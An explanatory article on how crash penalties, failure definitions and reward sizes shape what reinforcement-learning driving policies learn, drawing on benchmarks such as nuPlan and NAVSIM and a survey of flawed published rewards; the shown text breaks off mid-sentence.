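# How penalties for crashes and other rare failures shape what self-driving cars learn

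## What it means to learn from a crash

Reinforcement learning trains software on the results of its actions. The software tries something, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the software to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In self-driving research, the scoring rule usually gives points for progress along the route and deducts points for a collision. The older and more familiar approach is to train on labelled examples, where someone has recorded the right action for each situation. Points can be deducted for a crash without anyone knowing the right action, which makes crashes attractive as training material but also causes most of the difficulties in learning from them.

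### One drive

Suppose a simulated car has to cover 800 metres of city street (the figures here are illustrative). Ten times a second, the software receives an observation of where the other vehicles are, where the lane runs and what colour the traffic lights are. It then picks an action, some combination of steering and acceleration. The learned rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. In current systems it is a neural network, often one that assigns a probability to each possible action. After every action, the simulator advances the scene by a tenth of a second and the scoring rule gives a reward, such as 0.1 for each metre of progress and a crash penalty of −100 for hitting something.

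An episode is one training drive, from the start to arrival, failure or time-out, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A car that arrives has a return of 80, while a car that collides at the 500-metre mark has a return of 50 − 100 = −50. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the drives the policy might produce.

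Many algorithms also apply a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. Seen from a given action, the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ partly determines how long before a crash an action can occur and still be penalized significantly for it. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision penalty of −100 adds about −60 to the return for an action taken five seconds earlier, and about −5 for one taken thirty seconds earlier.

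The value function forecasts the return from a given situation onwards. Suppose the car is at the 500-metre mark, approaching a junction where a queue of stopped vans hides the cross street, and the policy drives straight through at full speed, which ends in a collision one time in fifty. Ignoring the discount, forty-nine drives in fifty collect another 30 points and the fiftieth loses 100, so the value is 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 100 = 27.4. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the forecast is already lower than the 30 points it would be at a clear junction.

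That leaves the step in which the policy changes. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator*, describe the common arrangement of two networks: an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates the value function. After each step the algorithm works out how much better or worse things went than the critic had forecast:

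A = r + γV(next situation) − V(this situation)

The policy gradient is the direction to adjust the actor's weights so that actions with a positive A become more likely and actions with a negative A less likely. If the critic still forecast 27.4 just before impact, the collision gives A = −100 − 27.4 = −127.4, and the algorithm makes a large update to lower the probability of whatever action the car took last.

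### A score without a correction

But the car's last action was probably not the mistake. A tenth of a second before impact, no action would have helped. Perhaps the car should have slowed five seconds earlier, or perhaps it drove well and the other driver ran a red light. The penalty is −100 in each case. Learning from a crash is therefore indirect, because the training algorithm receives a signal that something went wrong but not which action caused it. Working out which earlier decisions were responsible is called credit assignment. Knox and colleagues point out that it is particularly hard in driving, since much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes known only at the end, possibly after minutes or hours.

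A second gap remains even when the blame is assigned to the right moment. *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, a set of university lecture slides, uses the standard terms "instructive feedback", which names the correct action whatever the learner did, and "evaluative feedback", which depends entirely on the action taken. A crash penalty is evaluative. It lowers the score for carrying on at full speed but doesn't indicate whether to brake, creep forward or change lanes.

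In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed how penalising one choice shifts probability to the others. They studied language models solving mathematics problems, but the algebra applies to any policy that chooses among discrete options in the same way. Suppose a policy gives 60% to holding speed, 30% to braking and 10% to changing lanes, and the car holds speed and crashes. Their update lowers the raw score for holding speed in proportion to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. On the same scale, it raises the score for braking by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the score for changing lanes by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Braking gains three times as much as changing lanes because the policy already gave it three times the probability, and the calculation doesn't include whether braking was the right choice.

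Training on penalties alone can work surprisingly well. Zhu and colleagues penalized a mathematics model for wrong answers, with no reward for right ones, and it still improved on the original model, often matching algorithms that used both penalties and rewards. They argue that the penalties suppressed errors and so made the model more likely to give good answers it already had some tendency to produce. If they are right, this approach is much more promising for a driving policy that already has some sensible habits than for one that has none.

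### What recorded human driving leaves out

In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to copy recorded human driving, the obvious source of sensible habits. Each observation is labeled with what the human did next, so the method needs no scoring rule, and there is plenty of data. However, the recordings include few crashes because competent drivers rarely have them.

At the robotaxi company Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network, *ChauffeurNet*, on 30 million examples of expert driving, about 60 days' worth, and found that pure copying was not enough. On a narrow street, the model would get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it, where a human would have edged past. The training data contained no real collisions, so the need to avoid them was only implicit in the examples. They also found that a network given its own recent motion as input can learn the wrong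 cue for stopping at a stop sign. Because the human in the recordings is already slowing down, the network learns to stop when it is already slowing down, so it never starts to brake when it drives by itself.

They created the missing failures by altering the recorded data. They shifted the car by up to half a metre, turned its heading, fitted a new path through the altered position, and let some of these paths run into other vehicles or off the road. A separate term in the training objective penalised overlap between the car's predicted position and anything else in the scene. They did this without reinforcement learning, so it is not the only way to include collisions in training.

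The gap did not close as datasets grew, because it comes from how people collect the data. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) argues that an expert recording supplies one good path but very few comparisons with the unsafe paths right next to it. Two paths can have nearly the same shape even though only one of them hits a cyclist.

World models, which are networks that generate video of what will happen next from the current camera image and a planned path for the car, show this gap clearly. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested two existing world models on 100 dashcam scenes of real accidents, starting each model half a second before impact. One generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and the other in 12%. Most often the generated car left the prescribed path,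 for instance by slowing down in time, and in other clips the oncoming vehicle faded out of the picture. The team attributes this to survivorship bias. When a dangerous moment does appear in a routine driving log, the driver nearly always avoids a crash, so the network learns from repeated examples of danger followed by safety.

Their own model, trained on a mix of routine driving and accident footage, generated the collision in 86% of the scenes and a false collision in 8% of similar-looking but uneventful clips. The 86% probably overstates its ability, since the test accidents came from the same collection as the training accidents. The older models' rates of 9% and 12% matter more, because a planner that relied on either model to preview its options would have little reason to brake.

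*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), another Waymo and Google study, tested how much an explicit penalty adds to imitation. It trained policies on over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, with and without a simple reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and staying on the road. On the hardest scenarios, policies trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than those trained with imitation alone. They also did better than policies trained with reinforcement learning alone, which tended to swerve and accelerate abruptly. The other road users in these tests replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car, but the results are still decent evidence that each kind of training makes up for weaknesses in the other. Human recordings teach most of ordinary driving, and the reward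 matters most in situations the recordings rarely include.

### Penalty, punishment and "negative reinforcement"

In psychology, a crash penalty is punishment, because it is a stimulus used to make a behaviour less likely. People often call it negative reinforcement, but reinforcement always makes a behaviour more likely, according to the *reinforcement* entry in the glossary of neurotoxicology terms from IUPAC, the international chemistry union. Reinforcement is positive when it uses a desirable stimulus and negative when it removes or withholds an unpleasant one.

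*Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* (Heidenreich and Pedersen, 2026) discusses animals that charge or growl at a keeper. If the keeper backs away, the animal has got rid of something unpleasant and is more likely to charge next time. This is true negative reinforcement, and it involves no punishment.

A crash penalty does the opposite, making the actions that preceded it less likely. The nearest psychological term is positive punishment. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, a review of that research, uses the term for cases in which a behaviour causes an adverse event. The match is imperfect because a crash usually ends the episode as well. The car in the example above also loses the 30 points it would have earned on the remaining 300 metres, and psychologists call the loss of something pleasant negative punishment. Some driving rewards resemble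 negative reinforcement instead. Lu and colleagues deducted points at every step while the car was within a metre of another vehicle, so steering away stopped the deductions.

None of this affects the algorithm, which only adds up numbers, but it matters to readers because the looser usage is common in the machine-learning literature. Zhu and colleagues, for example, use it in their title for what are plainly penalties on wrong answers. "Crash penalty" is the safer term. It means a negative reward given when a collision or another defined failure occurs, without implying any theory about what the car undergoes.

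### The car that learns by saying "ouch"

Such theories are easy to find. In March 2017 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was travelling at 38 mph in a 40 mph zone when a Honda turned across its path. The Uber car hit the Honda, then a traffic light, and landed on its side. No one was hurt, and the police ticketed the Honda's driver for failing to yield. An industry analyst complained that the Uber car should have slowed anyway, because stationary traffic in the neighbouring lanes blocked the view of the junction.

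In an article about the crash for The Conversation, Welsh rightly pointed out that nobody can open a neural network and find the line of code that failed to slow the car down. But the article's account of how such a car might learn from a collision is wrong in important ways. Welsh suggested that the control system might not quantify the risk properly until the car hits something. After the impact, its value function would record the digital equivalent of "ouch", and Uber's cars would "hopefully" do better at similar junctions in future.

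In standard terms, the "ouch" is the reward. The value function is the forecast, and it is useful only if it is low before the impact, while the car is still approaching the blind junction. The article also moves from Uber's use of deep learning, a broad family of methods, to reinforcement learning in particular, without evidence that Uber trained its driving decisions that way.

Lu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for driving typically takes place in simulation. Delavari and colleagues explain that the method needs a great deal of trial and error, which would be dangerous on public roads. When a car trained this way crashes on a real road, the crash itself does not change the car's network. It affects the driving policy later, after people examine the crash, extract data from it and build simulations.

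Published research includes several versions of that route. Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a classifier on about 85,000 short stretches of driving. A simulator had replayed each stretch with the company's planning software in control, and people had labelled whether it led to a collision or near miss. The classifier then picked out the hardest stretches from millions of others, and the policy practised on them in simulation. The Wisconsin team's model learned from 6,194 dashcam clips of other people's crashes. *RefineDrive* (2026) needs no physical crashes. Its method runs an already trained policy through recorded scenarios, uses a simulator to find the paths that end in an at-fault collision or leave the drivable area, and prepares corrections for them. It then retrains the policy, first on the corrections and then by reinforcement learning.

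Each of these routes involves steps that the "ouch" leaves out. Someone has to define the failure, which is awkward in the Tempe case because the police blamed the other driver and the analyst blamed the car. Someone also has to decide how heavily to penalize it relative to the value of getting passengers where they are going. The engineers then have to obtain examples, which are scarce, and the algorithm has to assign credit among the hundreds of decisions that came before each one. Next, someone has to check how the new policy behaves, because a car could also avoid collisions by never leaving the kerb. If the old policy is already on the road, the developer has to repair it there without spoiling the driving it did well.

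## Deciding which events count as failures

Before developers can penalise failures, they need a test for failure that a computer can apply to every drive. The simplest test is whether the car was in a collision. Developers can narrow this to collisions that were the car's fault, grade collisions by severity, or widen the test to include events without contact, such as near misses or running a red light at an empty junction.

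### Any collision, or only the car's fault

Counting every collision as a failure means nobody has to judge fault. It also captures crashes that someone else caused but a careful driver could have avoided, which may include the Uber crash in Tempe.

Counting every crash as a failure can penalize a self-driving car for waiting at a light. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, and its car was stationary in 82 of them, or 44%. In one case, a truck hit a Waymo from behind while the Waymo was waiting at a light.

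The remaining 104 are not a count of bad decisions either. In 65 of them the Waymo was driving straight, so it could have failed to brake or somebody could have swerved into it. Waymo may also have partly caused some of the 82, since a car can stop abruptly or in a bad place. The government filings describe the crashes only in general terms, so outsiders can't sort them much further. The total also depends on how much the cars drive. Waymo's crashes in the county rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as its fleet grew, while its crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

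Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so the other vehicles don't react to the car being trained. If the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded vehicle behind drives into it. Counting that collision as a failure would penalise the car for a limitation of the simulator.

Two widely used benchmarks therefore count only at-fault collisions. nuPlan (2023) tests driving software in scenes of up to 15 seconds, with other traffic that either replays its recorded movements or reacts to the car. NAVSIM, which uses data derived from nuPlan, takes a single four-second plan from the software and checks it against replayed traffic. The rules for both appear in Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, and Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for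 NAVSIM*. A collision means that the box drawn around the car overlaps the box around something else. The car is at fault if:

- it collides with something stationary;
- its front hits a moving road user;
- its side is the point of contact while it is in a junction or across more than one lane.

The stationary-object rule covers driving into parked vehicles and queues, regardless of how they came to be there. The recordings contain only what the human-driven car's sensors could see, and Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle can therefore appear suddenly in front of the simulated car. The rule also needs a speed below which an object counts as stationary. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, which documents an open-source version of the newer NAVSIM scoring, gives a threshold of 0.05 m/s. Under that threshold, a car that scrapes its side against a stopped van sticking out into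 the lane is at fault, but if the van were moving at 0.1 m/s, the same scrape would count only if the car was in a junction or across two lanes.

Under the front-impact rule, a self-driving car that runs into the vehicle ahead is at fault, regardless of what the other driver did just before. This holds even when the other driver cuts in and brakes so hard that the car can't avoid the collision. If the Uber car struck the Honda with its front, it would be at fault under this rule, contrary to the judgement of the Tempe police.

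The side-impact rule covers careless lane changes and pulling out in front of traffic. It leaves out right of way, so a car that crosses on green counts as at fault when a driver running the red light hits its side. Outside junctions, a car that stays in its lane never counts as at fault for a side collision with a moving vehicle, even if braking slightly would have prevented it.

None of the rules assigns fault to the car when a moving vehicle hits it from behind. The Waymo waiting at the light is therefore not at fault, but neither is a car that is hit after braking hard on an open road for no reason. Penalizing only at-fault crashes does little to train a policy to avoid such braking.

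Researchers can check such rules by applying them to the human drivers in the recordings. In nuPlan, replayed human driving scored 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and the best planner scored 98, so some of the planner's apparent 2% failure rate is probably error in the test. In the NAVSIM data, Dauner and colleagues traced many of the low human scores to wrongly drawn bounding boxes or an oversized outline of the car. They removed scenes where the human's overall score was below 80, which cleans up the data but would also remove any scene in which the human really drove badly.

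Developers can also decide later which collisions count as failures. Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module* detects a collision with any road user and records whether it mainly involved the front, rear or side of the car. This seems the better starting point for training data, because engineers can change the fault rule later without repeating the drives.

### One category or a scale

Many reward functions for driving use a fixed crash penalty, which is easy to understand and check. But Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a slow bump then gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Most of the crashes counted are also minor. Just over 80% of the 2026 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

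The smallest change from treating all collisions alike is to count only those above a threshold. An older benchmark for the CARLA simulator, described in CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, counted only collisions above a set impact, with separate totals for vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. NAVSIM and nuPlan give half marks instead of zero for an at-fault collision with a traffic cone or similar object. Grading collisions by what the car hit also means deciding whose injuries matter most, which is both an ethical and a technical choice.

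A finer scale requires a measure of crash severity. Simulators can calculate damage, but Abouelazm and colleagues consider this extremely difficult on real roads. *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, documentation from the testing-software company Foretellix, uses delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact. The car's own speed is a cruder measure but is always available. One formula in the review sets the penalty at −x(v² + 0.5), where v is the speed at impact and x scales the penalty.

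Speed at impact can reveal a large difference between two policies with similar collision scores. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of DrivoR, a network that plans a path from camera images. One version imitated recorded human driving. For the other, they first trained a small "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning in self-play, where copies of the policy also drove the other vehicles. The teacher received the exact position of everything around it, which kept computation low enough to train for 25 billion steps. DrivoR then drove in self-play for 150 million steps using simple rendered images, and learned to match the path the teacher would have taken from each situation DrivoR reached. Finally, they adapted its image processing to real camera pictures.

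Across 345 scenarios in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, the imitation version's average speed at collision was 5.27 m/s and the self-play version's was 1.95 m/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at the higher speed carries about seven times as much.

The collision scores come from another test, NAVSIM-v2, where 100 means no at-fault collisions:

| Measure | Imitation | Self-play |
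|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM: mean speed at collision | 5.27 m/s | 1.95 m/s |
| NAVSIM-v2: no-collision score, recorded starting positions | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| NAVSIM-v2: no-collision score, altered starting positions | 90.2 | 93.7 |

Self-play is modestly safer on the scores alone. The collision speeds suggest a much bigger difference in how badly people might get hurt, but the two tests use different scenes, so their results shouldn't be multiplied together. Average collision speed can also be misleading, because a policy could lower it by adding many slow collisions.

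Caution hurt the self-play version in the hardest HUGSIM scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause a crash. It scored 21.6 for overall driving, compared with 32.5 for the imitation version. Rowe and colleagues found that the self-play version gave way and often got stuck, while the imitation version tended to drive fast enough to get away. Across all the scenarios, the self-play version scored slightly higher, at 38.5 to 35.7.

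The experiment doesn't show that grading crashes by speed made the collisions gentler, because the two versions differed in almost everything about their training. The teacher's penalty also depended on speed, but only weakly. For a collision at v m/s it was −(α + 0.1v), with α drawn at random between 0 and 3 during training and fixed at 3 for the careful driving style used in the tests. At α = 3, the penalty is 3.53 for a collision at 5.27 m/s and 3.20 for one at 1.95 m/s, a difference of about 10%. Under the squared formula, the penalty for the faster collision is 6.6 times as large. Two developers could therefore both claim to account for severity while giving their policies very different incentives to slow down before an unavoidable crash.

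A reward can also combine a yes-or-no test with a graded score. *RefineDrive* adds a score to its yes-or-no safety test, based on how far and how soon a path breaches each safety limit, because the test alone doesn't show which of two unsafe paths is worse. Every path that passes the test still gets a higher reward than every path that fails it.

### Near misses

If only collisions count, passing a cyclist with 10 cm to spare scores the same as leaving a metre and a half. Abouelazm and colleagues object to this and recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk. Near misses are also more common than crashes, so counting them provides more examples. Slides on the website of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, recommend counting crashes and injuries for fleets that have driven a great deal and substitute measures for those that haven't.

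The most common substitute is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and heading. For one vehicle directly behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A 20 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives

TTC = 20 / 10 = 2 s.

This isn't a near miss in either benchmark. The limit is 0.95 seconds in nuPlan and 0.9 seconds in NAVSIM, so at this closing speed the car would fail the test only if the gap shrank to about 9 m.

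A time-to-collision (TTC) of two seconds can describe quite different situations. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the car behind has to brake at a rate of (closing speed)² / (2 × gap) to avoid hitting it. With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, that rate is 2.5 m/s². With a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, it is 5 m/s², which is hard braking.

TTC raises false alarms because it assumes that nobody will brake or turn. Suppose a car brakes steadily at 3 m/s² to stop one metre behind a stationary queue. At 2 m from the last vehicle, it is still moving at about 2.4 m/s, so its TTC is 0.8 seconds and the car fails both benchmarks' tests during an ordinary stop. Replayed human driving in nuPlan scored 94 out of 100 on TTC, compared with 99 on at-fault collisions. Some of the TTC failures may have been real tailgating or late braking, but probably not all of them were.

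TTC also misses some dangers. If a car is 5 m behind a lorry on a motorway and both are doing 25 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so there is no finite TTC and the required braking is zero. If the lorry then brakes at 6 m/s² and the car takes one second to respond, the gap shrinks to 2 m and is closing at 6 m/s, and the car can't prevent a collision by braking equally hard. Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, is only 0.2 seconds in this case, which reveals the danger before the lorry brakes. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC because a short headway is not necessarily critical. That is true at any given moment, but a policy that is never penalised for a short headway has no incentive to keep its distance until it is too late.

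Post-encroachment time (PET), designed for crossing paths, is the time between one road user leaving the patch of road where the paths cross and the other arriving there. If a cyclist clears the patch at 4.0 seconds and a car enters it at 4.5, PET is half a second. TTC can miss this encounter because the two would never collide at constant speeds. However, PET is undefined when the car brakes hard and stops just short of the cyclist's path, and it can be calculated only after both have passed.

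TTC and PET both require a detected second road user, so they don't help at a blind junction. *Proportion of Stopping Distance (PSD)*, a danger measure in the online catalogue Criticality Metrics, is the distance to a possible conflict area divided by the distance the car needs to stop. If the PSD is below 1, the car can no longer stop in time. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so its PSD is 2 when it is 20 m from a junction.

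Because near-miss tests err in both directions, it makes sense to treat a near miss as weaker evidence than a collision. The NAVSIM and nuPlan benchmarks both do this. An at-fault collision with a road user reduces the whole score to zero, while failing the time-to-collision (TTC) test removes at most 5/12 of the score in NAVSIM and 5/16 in nuPlan.

### Leaving the road and running red lights

Most red-light violations end without a crash. If one in 200 causes a collision (an illustrative figure), a policy penalised only for collisions saves time on 199 violations for every one that is penalised. Penalising the violation itself gives the policy a signal every time it runs a red light. Rowe and colleagues penalised running red lights and leaving the road as well as collisions.

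One argument against counting every broken rule as a failure is that breaking a rule is sometimes the right thing to do. A car may have to mount an empty verge to avoid a child. In NAVSIM, that manoeuvre scores zero if even one corner of the car leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas that count as drivable. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the reward functions they reviewed had no mechanism for relaxing a rule when circumstances required it.

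Detecting red-light violations also requires accurate records of the light's colour. Dauner and colleagues tried to include a red-light check in the first version of NAVSIM, but it frequently flagged human drivers who had done nothing wrong. The recordings' traffic-light data had been processed to fill gaps and wasn't reliable enough, so they left the check out. NAVSIM-v2 includes it and waives a penalty if the recorded human driver incurred the same one. This removes many false alarms, but it also means the policy isn't penalised for running a red light where the human really did run it.

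## Setting the size of the crash penalty

A test for failure determines when a car loses points, but not how many. The car on the 800-metre street lost 100 points for a collision and earned 80 for a completed trip. If it crashed at the 500-metre mark, it had already earned 50 points, so it ended with −50. A policy that crashed there on six trips out of ten and completed the other four would average 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 2 points, which is better than the 0 points it would score by staying parked.

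### The break-even penalty

Suppose staying parked scores 0, a completed trip scores +1 and a trip that ends in a crash scores −r. If the policy crashes with probability q, its average score per trip is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−r) = 1 − q(1 + r)

Driving beats staying parked only while this is above zero, which means

q < 1/(1 + r)

With r = 1, driving is worthwhile for any policy that crashes on fewer than half its trips, and with r = 99 the limit falls to one trip in 100. Solving for r gives r = 1/q − 1, where q is the highest crash rate the developer would tolerate. A developer who would tolerate at most one crash per million trips therefore needs r = 999,999, a crash penalty about a million times the reward for a completed trip.

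A limit of one serious injury per million trips is looser than the standard Waymo's fleet already meets. Its 2026 crash rate in Los Angeles County was fewer than six per million miles, or at most about one crash per 33,000 trips of five miles. Fewer than 1% of those crashes caused a suspected serious injury, which is less than one per 3.3 million such trips.

In the formula, r is the score of the whole crashed trip relative to the other two outcomes, so it can differ a lot from the collision penalty in the code. Because r is relative, multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. Points for progress before the crash make r smaller, and so do deductions for standing still, which lower the score for parking. On the 800-metre street, setting the tolerated crash rate at one per million trips would require a crashed trip to score about −80 million.

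A trained car can crash far less often than the break-even probability of 1/(1 + r) if driving safely loses it few points. But the same ratio also determines which small risks raise its expected score. If squeezing past a cyclist adds 0.01 to the trip's score, doing so raises the expected score whenever it increases the probability of a crash by less than roughly 0.01/(1 + r). That threshold is one in 10,000 when r is 99, and one in 100 million when r is a million.

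### Nine published rewards

In 2021, Knox and colleagues applied this reasoning to published research. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily chose ten to study closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

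They proposed eight sanity checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four means that something is wrong:

- unsafe shaping, meaning extra rewards for behaviour thought to help, with no good reason to believe they leave the best policy unchanged;
- a ranking of drives that contradicts what nearly everyone would prefer;
- a tolerance of risk that people would not accept;
- a loophole that trained policies learn to exploit.

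The remaining four are warning signs: leaving out an outcome that matters, counting one outcome twice, tuning the reward by trial and error, and describing the task incompletely. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping. One deducted points for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight of the thirteen were studied closely, and none separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes the researchers actually wanted.

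To check the ranking of drives, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays where it was parked. They could do this for nine of the ten rewards, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, which they said nobody should judge by real-world standards.)

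The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues took to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the penalty for wrecking the car equalled the reward for two hundredths of a millimetre of progress. CIRL, a 2018 system that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. But it also added the car's speed in km/h to the reward ten times a second, so a car doing 60 km/h gained 100 points in a sixth of a second.

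These rewards gave the car some reason not to crash, because a crash forfeited the points from the rest of the route. Under the CARLA reward, completing a kilometre scored 1,003 points, while crashing halfway scored 501. But the deterrent shrank as the car neared its destination, and a crash with ten metres to go lost it very few points.

Two rewards passed the ranking check, so Knox and colleagues went on to measure how much risk each one tolerated. They looked for the indifference point, the probability p of completing the trip at which driving and parking have the same average return G:

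G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This is the break-even calculation again, with q = 1 − p and without the convenient scores of 0 and +1. Isele and colleagues, for instance, trained a car in 2018 to cross junctions with a blocked view. Their reward was +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed a four-second crossing and a parked car that ran out the 20-second time limit, which gives

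p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Driving therefore scored better than parking for any policy that crashed on fewer than 16.5% of its crossings. At that rate, a car completes about five crossings for each crash and travels half a crossing on the attempt that ends in the crash. With crossings of about 20 metres, it crashes once every 110 metres.

The other was LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving among crowds. Its penalty was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), or more than 2,300 points at the assumed speed of 1.35 m/s. The table compares it with the other three.

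| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip | Break-even crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: crashing beats parking |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None: crashing beats parking |
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% |

(For LeTS-Drive, the appendix by Knox and colleagues prints a crash return of −515.71, which omits the speed term. Their published indifference point fits −2,342.)

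LeTS-Drive's break-even of 3.8% applies to trips of only 40 metres, so it amounts to about one collision per kilometre. For comparison, Knox and colleagues calculated a crash rate for drunk teenagers by multiplying the American rate for 16- and 17-year-olds by 37, the estimated effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. Under all nine rewards, a policy that crashed as often as a drunk teenager scored better by driving than by parking. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest, driving scored better for policies that crashed up to 2,000 times as often as that.

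In this calculation, Knox and colleagues left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They assumed that the car drove about as well as it could until the crash, and they used a one-kilometre route where a paper didn't give enough information to work out the length. They expected that other reasonable choices would not change the overall pattern. They are probably right for the rewards where crashing scored hundreds or thousands of points more than parking.

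The LeTS-Drive result depends more on what counts as not driving. Knox and colleagues had the parked car sit in the simulation until time ran out, which scored −120. If the operator instead never sends the car out and the score is 0, driving is always the worse choice, since even a perfect trip scores −31. The same change lowers the break-even point for Isele and colleagues' reward from 16.5% to 7.3%. The human figures also include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator counts every bump, so the real gap is somewhat narrower than it looks.

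### A reward from 2026

The papers in that survey are now at least six years old, but the problem persists in newer work. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, trained driving policies in two of CARLA's simulated towns and tested them in two others. Their reward deducts 500 points for a collision, which looks substantial until one adds up the rest. Twenty times a second, the car receives

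r = 50Δρ − 10 min(d, 1.5)² − 50 min(e, 0.5)² − |v − 5| − 2|u| − 2[reversing] − 20[wrong lane] − 20[off road] − 5 × (lane crossings) − 500 × (collisions) + 200[goal] + s − 0.05

Here Δρ is progress since the last step, capped at 0.5 in either direction. The car's distance from the reference path is d, its heading error is e, and v and u are its forward and sideways speeds, presumably in m/s. Each square bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The slow-driving term s is −2 for each step the car spends below 1 km/h and becomes −50 once the car has stayed below that speed for ten seconds.

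An episode ends when the car reaches or overshoots the goal, collides, spends one second off the road or three in the wrong lane, stays below 1 km/h for ten seconds, or uses up 2,000 steps. A parked car therefore lasts 200 steps. If it is correctly positioned in its lane, it loses 5 points per step for missing the target speed, 2 for being slow and 0.05 for time, with the larger slow-driving penalty on the last step:

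199 × (−7.05) − 55.05 = −1,458

Now take a car that drives perfectly at 5 m/s along a 100-metre route (an assumed length) and crashes halfway. That also takes 200 steps. If progress is in metres, its return is

50 × 50 − 200 × 0.05 − 500 = 1,990

The formula doesn't specify a unit for progress. Metres seem likely, because a cap of 0.5 per step would be pointless if progress were a fraction of the route. With fractions, the crash would return 25 − 10 − 500 = −485, which is still more than parking would return.

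In metres, the collision penalty would have to be about 3,950 points just to make the two equal. A completed trip scores 5,180 points, 6,638 more than parking, so tolerating only one crash per million trips would require a penalty of about 6.6 billion points.

Most of the trouble comes from the deductions for standing still. They add up to 141 points a second, so a car loses as many points by waiting three and a half seconds as by colliding. In traffic, a car stuck behind a stopped van would lose fewer points by hitting it than by waiting ten seconds. But Khanzada and Kwon trained and tested on empty roads, where a car never has to wait for anyone, so penalizing stopping makes more sense there.

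Their best method averaged 0.05 collisions per kilometre in one test town and none in the other, over about 59 km of driving. A reward can evidently fail the check that compares crashing with staying parked and still not produce a car that crashes all the time, because completing the trip scores far more than crashing. However, 59 km without traffic is far too little to show whether a policy is safer than a drunk teenage driver, who has roughly one reported crash every 2,000 km by Knox and colleagues' estimate. Anyone who adds traffic to this simulation should change the reward first.

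### The car that never moves

Researchers usually defend small penalties, despite their leniency, by arguing that with a large penalty a policy learns early in training not to drive at all. Suppose an untrained policy crashes on half its trips. With r = 999,999, its average score for driving is about −500,000, against 0 for staying parked. The training algorithm correctly makes the car stay parked, and a parked car gathers no experience to improve from. Knox and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy scores worse even though a much better policy exists.

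Not driving is sometimes the right decision for a fully trained car, just as people stay at home in a severe storm. The difficulty is getting the car through training, and Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to do that.

Developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, first trained a basic model to imitate a small set of human drives recorded on a driving simulator. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, which proposes its own action and also sets a mixing weight λ:

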